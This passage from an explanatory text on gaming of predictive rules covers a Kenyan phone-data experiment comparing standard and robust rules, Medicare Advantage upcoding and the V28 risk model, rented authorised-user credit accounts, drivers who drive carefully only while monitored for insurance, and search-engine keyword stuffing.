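| Texts received | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners make more calls and send fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters. When γ = 1, a weight of w_j changes the behaviour by w_j/α_j, which raises the payment by w_j²/α_j. Summed over the covariates, the expected rise is 5.2 cents under the standard rule and 1.1 cents under the robust one. Texts sent account for most of the difference, because their weight is cut sharply and the rise in payment is proportional to the square of the weight.

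### What the participants did

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the classification rule and could use sliders to work out what different behaviour would earn them.

Participants who saw the rule for income made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in weeks without a reward. With the standard weights, these changes raise the average payment by about 13 cents, or 4% of the $3.30 average. Participants who had to guess the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, which would have lowered their payments by about 9 cents. Chance could explain each of these changes in calls and texts, so the size of both payment shifts is very uncertain.

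The errors below are root mean squared errors in dollars. "All three" combines the rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard, income | Robust, income | Standard, all three | Robust, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Rule hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Rule published | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

When the rules were published, the robust rule's error was 5% lower than the standard rule's for income and 13% lower for all three outcomes together. Publishing the standard rules raised their error by 23%, while switching from hidden standard rules to published robust ones would have raised the error by only 8%.

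Part of the robust rules' advantage may have nothing to do with gaming. Even when participants didn't see the rule and couldn't tell which one the app was using, the robust rules' error was 20 cents lower over the three outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the robust rules' smaller weights may have helped in general. If the same benefit applied when the rules were published, it would account for 20 cents of their 62-cent advantage there.

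The average shift explains little of the increase in error. For income, the standard rule's MSE was 10.5 when the rule was hidden and 15.0 when it was published. If the predictions were otherwise right on average, a shift of 13 cents adds only 0.13², or about 0.02, to the MSE. The rest of the increase must come from people responding in different ways or from chance. Chance may matter a lot, because the two MSEs come from 85 and 91 person-weeks.

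Phone use also predicted two of the outcomes, income and intelligence, poorly. In tests on people left out of the fit, three covariates explained 1.8% of the variance in income and 0.4% in intelligence. For income, this reduces the root mean squared error by less than 1% compared with a flat payment, which nobody can manipulate. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm that publishing a rule can do to its accuracy than of the value of phone data.

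Its design does rule out two other explanations for a shift. Sending texts doesn't change the income that a participant reported when she enrolled, so any rise in her predicted income is gaming. Participants also had to accept each week's offer before they saw it, so they couldn't choose a favourable rule. Selection could still bias the results, because the analysis leaves out weeks in which people failed to upload their data, and a participant who disliked her rule may have made less effort to upload.

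### Measuring the response with less effort

Few leaders can pay 1,557 people to manipulate their predictor, so Björkegren and colleagues compared their measurements of how hard each behaviour is to change with answers to hypothetical survey questions. Making a call was 1.4 times as hard to change as sending a text according to the survey, but 14 times as hard in the experiment. A robust rule based on the poor survey estimates would still do fairly well. Under the latest model of the participants' behaviour, its error in predicting income would be $3.64 when published, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on the experimental measurements and $3.88 for a standard rule.

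For intelligence, the same model predicts $4.98 with measured costs and $4.99 for the standard rule, so using the measured costs would gain a leader almost nothing. These are forecasts, not results. In the 2020 version, the model forecast an error of $4.66 for the published standard rule for income, but the actual error was $3.87.

Retraining would avoid having to measure costs, but it can be slow. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods fail, the MSE of an ordinary regression rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once agents responded. Retraining on all past data brought it down to 4.4 after three rounds and 1.96 after a thousand. The robust rule started at 1.94, but its MSE was 10.8 when the leader overestimated the costs by a factor of two and ignored how one behaviour affects the cost of another. That is poor, but far better than the first two rules in the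 retraining sequence.

### Medicare Advantage: when firms report the covariates

Members of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and some disabled people, can choose between the traditional "fee-for-service" programme and Medicare Advantage. In the traditional programme, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer an amount for each member that depends on her risk score, a prediction of her costs based on her recorded diagnoses. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a government agency, is the leader because it sets the formula. The insurers are the agents, and they report the diagnoses themselves.

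An insurer can therefore raise its income by recording more diagnoses for the same patients, a practice called upcoding. Comparing risk scores between the two programmes can't measure upcoding, because different people join each one. *Upcoding or Selection?* (Geruso and Layton, 2014) separates upcoding from this sorting by using the average score across both programmes in each county. Sorting alone doesn't change that average, but if insurers' coding raises the score of everyone who joins, the average rises with the share of people in Medicare Advantage.

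Suppose half the people in a county have a score of 0.8 and the other half 1.2, and the healthier half joins Medicare Advantage. If insurers then raise their members' scores by 10%, those members still look healthier, with an average of 0.88 compared with 1.2 in the traditional programme. But the county average has risen from 1.00 to 1.04, although nobody has become sicker.

In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) found that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have under fee-for-service, where diagnoses don't affect most payments. Doctors record the diagnoses but insurers receive the higher payments, and the increase was greatest where the insurer and doctors belonged to the same organisation. This suggests that the insurer has to persuade doctors to code more, which is easier when it employs them or they own it.

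An insurer may raise a patient's score without falsifying records, by looking harder for illnesses that really exist. Treating one early may even lower later costs. But CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis from the costs of fee-for-service patients, whose doctors have less reason to record everything. If an insurer records a mild illness that those doctors would have left out, the formula adds the payment for a typical case, so the predicted cost rises even when the patient's actual costs do not.

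### Correcting the formula

CMS has used two of the remedies from the earlier examples about homework marks. One is to correct for an expected shift, which federal law requires CMS to do by cutting all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9%. If one insurer's scores are 6% too high and another's are 16% too high, the cut leaves the first 0.3% too low and the second 9% too high. Insurers also keep nearly all of their incentive to report extra diagnoses, because each one still earns 94% of what it did before.

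The other remedy is to reduce or remove the weight on covariates that are easy to manipulate. Geruso recommended this for diagnoses in the University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). CMS later adopted a new risk model, V28, phased in between 2024 and 2026. Under V28, for example, a diagnosis of protein-calorie malnutrition or angina pectoris no longer raises payments. Both diagnoses leave considerable room for judgement.

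The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimates how much more the government pays for members of Medicare Advantage than it would pay for the same people under fee-for-service. According to Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026), its staff gave these figures:

| Year | Extra payment |
|---|---|
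| 2022 | 20% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 18% |
| 2025 | 17% |
| 2026 (projected) | 14% |

The fall coincides with the new model. Healthcare Dive reports that MedPAC's researchers attribute the lower estimate for 2026 to the model, and that analysts saw no effect on plans' benefits or availability. But CMS applied the model to all insurers over the same years, so there is no group under the old formula to compare them with.

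CMS adjusts payments for risk to stop insurers from seeking out patients who cost less to treat, and dropping a diagnosis also works against that goal. An insurer whose member really is malnourished now receives no extra money for her care, so it has a reason to attract other people instead.

### Error without any manipulation

The projected 14% for 2026 amounts to $76 billion, according to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). MedPAC (2026) estimates that favourable selection, in which people who cost less than their risk score predicts are more likely to join Medicare Advantage, raises payments by about 11%. Upcoding is a smaller factor, as Word & Brown report that coding accounts for about $22 billion, or roughly 4% of what fee-for-service would cost.

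Suppose two people have the same diagnoses and a predicted cost of $10,000 each. One avoids doctors and costs $8,000, while the other costs $12,000, so the prediction is right on average. If only the first joins a private plan, the government pays the insurer $2,000 too much, even though nobody has changed a covariate. Removing diagnoses from the formula can't correct this and may make it worse, because people with the same score would then differ more in their actual costs.

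The size of the coding effect is in dispute. Rebecca Buck of the Better Medicare Alliance, a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, questions the commission's method in *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), citing an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the effect at only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC acknowledges that the available data often make it impossible to separate all the causes of selection and coding, but argues that payments are too high whatever the causes. Overpayment is enough to show that the formula is biased for these patients, but a regulator who wants to correct it needs to know the causes, because removing a diagnosis addresses coding but not selection.

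### Rented credit histories

Applicants for credit can raise their scores by paying to become authorised users of a stranger's account, a practice that led FICO to reconsider these accounts. They get neither a card nor the account number, so their own borrowing and repayment don't change unless the higher score gets them a loan on better terms.

A scoring company can't simply discount the rented accounts and keep the genuine ones, because lenders generally report all authorised users to the credit bureaus without recording who is a spouse, a child or a paying stranger. US rules also require lenders to consider a spouse's shared accounts. The Federal Reserve introduced this requirement in the 1970s after women complained that lenders had reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names.

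In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how much an applicant could gain. They used 232,467 credit records from 2003 and a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. The model's scores run from 0 to 100 and give a person's rank, so a score of 25 means a quarter of people score no higher. The researchers added one excellent account to every record, 16 years old with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments.

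The average score rose by 6.9 points. Among people with at most two accounts of their own, it rose far more, from 44.6 to 64.0, because one more account makes up a large part of a short record. The new account made much less difference for people with several recent late payments.

Lenders often group borrowers by risk, from subprime (the riskiest) through near-prime to prime. The added account moved more than a quarter of subprime borrowers into near-prime and more than a third of near-prime borrowers into prime. Among subprime borrowers with at most two accounts, 46.8% became near-prime and another 3.6% became prime.

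These results fit with FICO's simulations, in which adding good accounts rarely lifted low scores into the 700s within a short time. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and the 700s are far above a subprime borrower's score. A smaller rise can still be worth paying for if it takes the borrower past a lender's cut-off.

The simulation measures only what applicants could do. Nobody in it rented an account, and the data predate the companies that began selling this service in 2007, so it can't show how much the average score of real applicants rose or how many more loans went bad. Avery and colleagues mention a Fitch Ratings study that found shared accounts on the records of people with high scores who had defaulted on mortgages. But more than a third of people in the Federal Reserve sample had such accounts, so one would expect to find many among defaulters even if nobody had rented any. The defaulters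 need to be compared with people who had equally high scores and repaid.

### What dropping the accounts would cost

Avery and colleagues also rebuilt the scoring model without shared accounts. They measured accuracy on new loans by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the share of bad borrowers who score below a cut-off minus the share of good borrowers who do, taken at the cut-off where this difference is largest. The statistic fell only from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points.

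Accuracy fell more for people with at most two accounts of their own, and authorised users in this group also lost an average of 5.2 points. So the people who could gain most from renting an account were also among those for whom genuine shared accounts were most informative. For instance, a child on a parent's account may be able to count on the parent's help in repaying a loan.

FICO planned to drop these accounts because lenders complained about the rental companies, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*. Marketplace's *My credit stinks. Can I borrow yours?* (2007) reported that FICO's early research indicated about 75% of consumers would see no change. That figure doesn't show how much the change would matter to the others. In the end, FICO only reduced the weight of these accounts.

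Regulators have tried to restrict the agents as well. In one settlement, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, prohibited a credit repair business from adding customers to accounts they can't use. Such a ban makes rented accounts harder to get but doesn't affect genuine ones, so it lowers the intervention bound without removing information from the predictor.

Money reports that about 16% of 21-year-olds are authorised users on someone else's credit card, almost twice the share in 2010, and that this status raises their credit scores by 22 to 42 points. If more parents add their children purely to improve the children's scores, a shared account may become a weaker sign of future repayment, even if nobody rents access to one.

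### Drivers who are careful while someone is watching

In usage-based car insurance, an insurer records a customer's driving for a limited time and uses the data to set her later premium. Kühne and colleagues cite work by Lee and co-authors showing that drivers change their behaviour during this period, which makes the insurer's predictions less accurate.

This case has elements of both gaming and improvement. Suppose a driver normally has a 10% chance of an accident in a year. While the insurer is monitoring her, she drives carefully enough to reduce this to 5%, and afterwards she goes back to her old habits. The lower risk is real during the monitoring. But the insurer wants to predict claims in later years, and for those years an estimate of 5% is half the true figure. To find out how much of the change lasts, the insurer would have to compare the same driver's claims or driving during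 and after the monitoring.

When customers can choose whether to be monitored, those who already drive well have more to gain from signing up. Lower claims among monitored customers therefore don't show that monitoring made anyone more careful. An insurer could separate the effect of monitoring from this selection effect by offering monitoring to a random group of customers and comparing everyone in that group, including those who decline, with customers who received no offer.

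### When changing a covariate costs almost nothing

Search engines once used the keywords tag, a line in a web page's code where the owner lists the page's topics. Most readers never see this line, so an owner could fill it with popular but irrelevant search terms without making the page worse for them. Google announced in 2009 that it ignored the tag in its web rankings. It lost little information by doing so because a page's visible text and the links to it also indicate its topic.

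A covariate can also become easy to change after the leader has fitted its predictor. For example, an employer may rank job applications by how closely they match an advertisement. Rewriting an application for each job used to take considerable time, but a language model can now do it in a minute. In the cost model from the Kenyan experiment, a weight w shifts the average prediction by w²/α when γ = 1. If a new tool reduces α to a tenth of its earlier value, the shift becomes ten times as large, even though the employer's predictor is the same. A rule that was robust before the tool existed can then put far too much weight on the wording of applications.

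The employer would learn this slowly at best from retraining, because it sees the job performance only of the people it hires. If it hires only applicants whose wording matches well, it never learns how the others would have done. It could instead interview a random sample of all applicants, give them a supervised work test, and check whether the wording of their applications still predicts the result.
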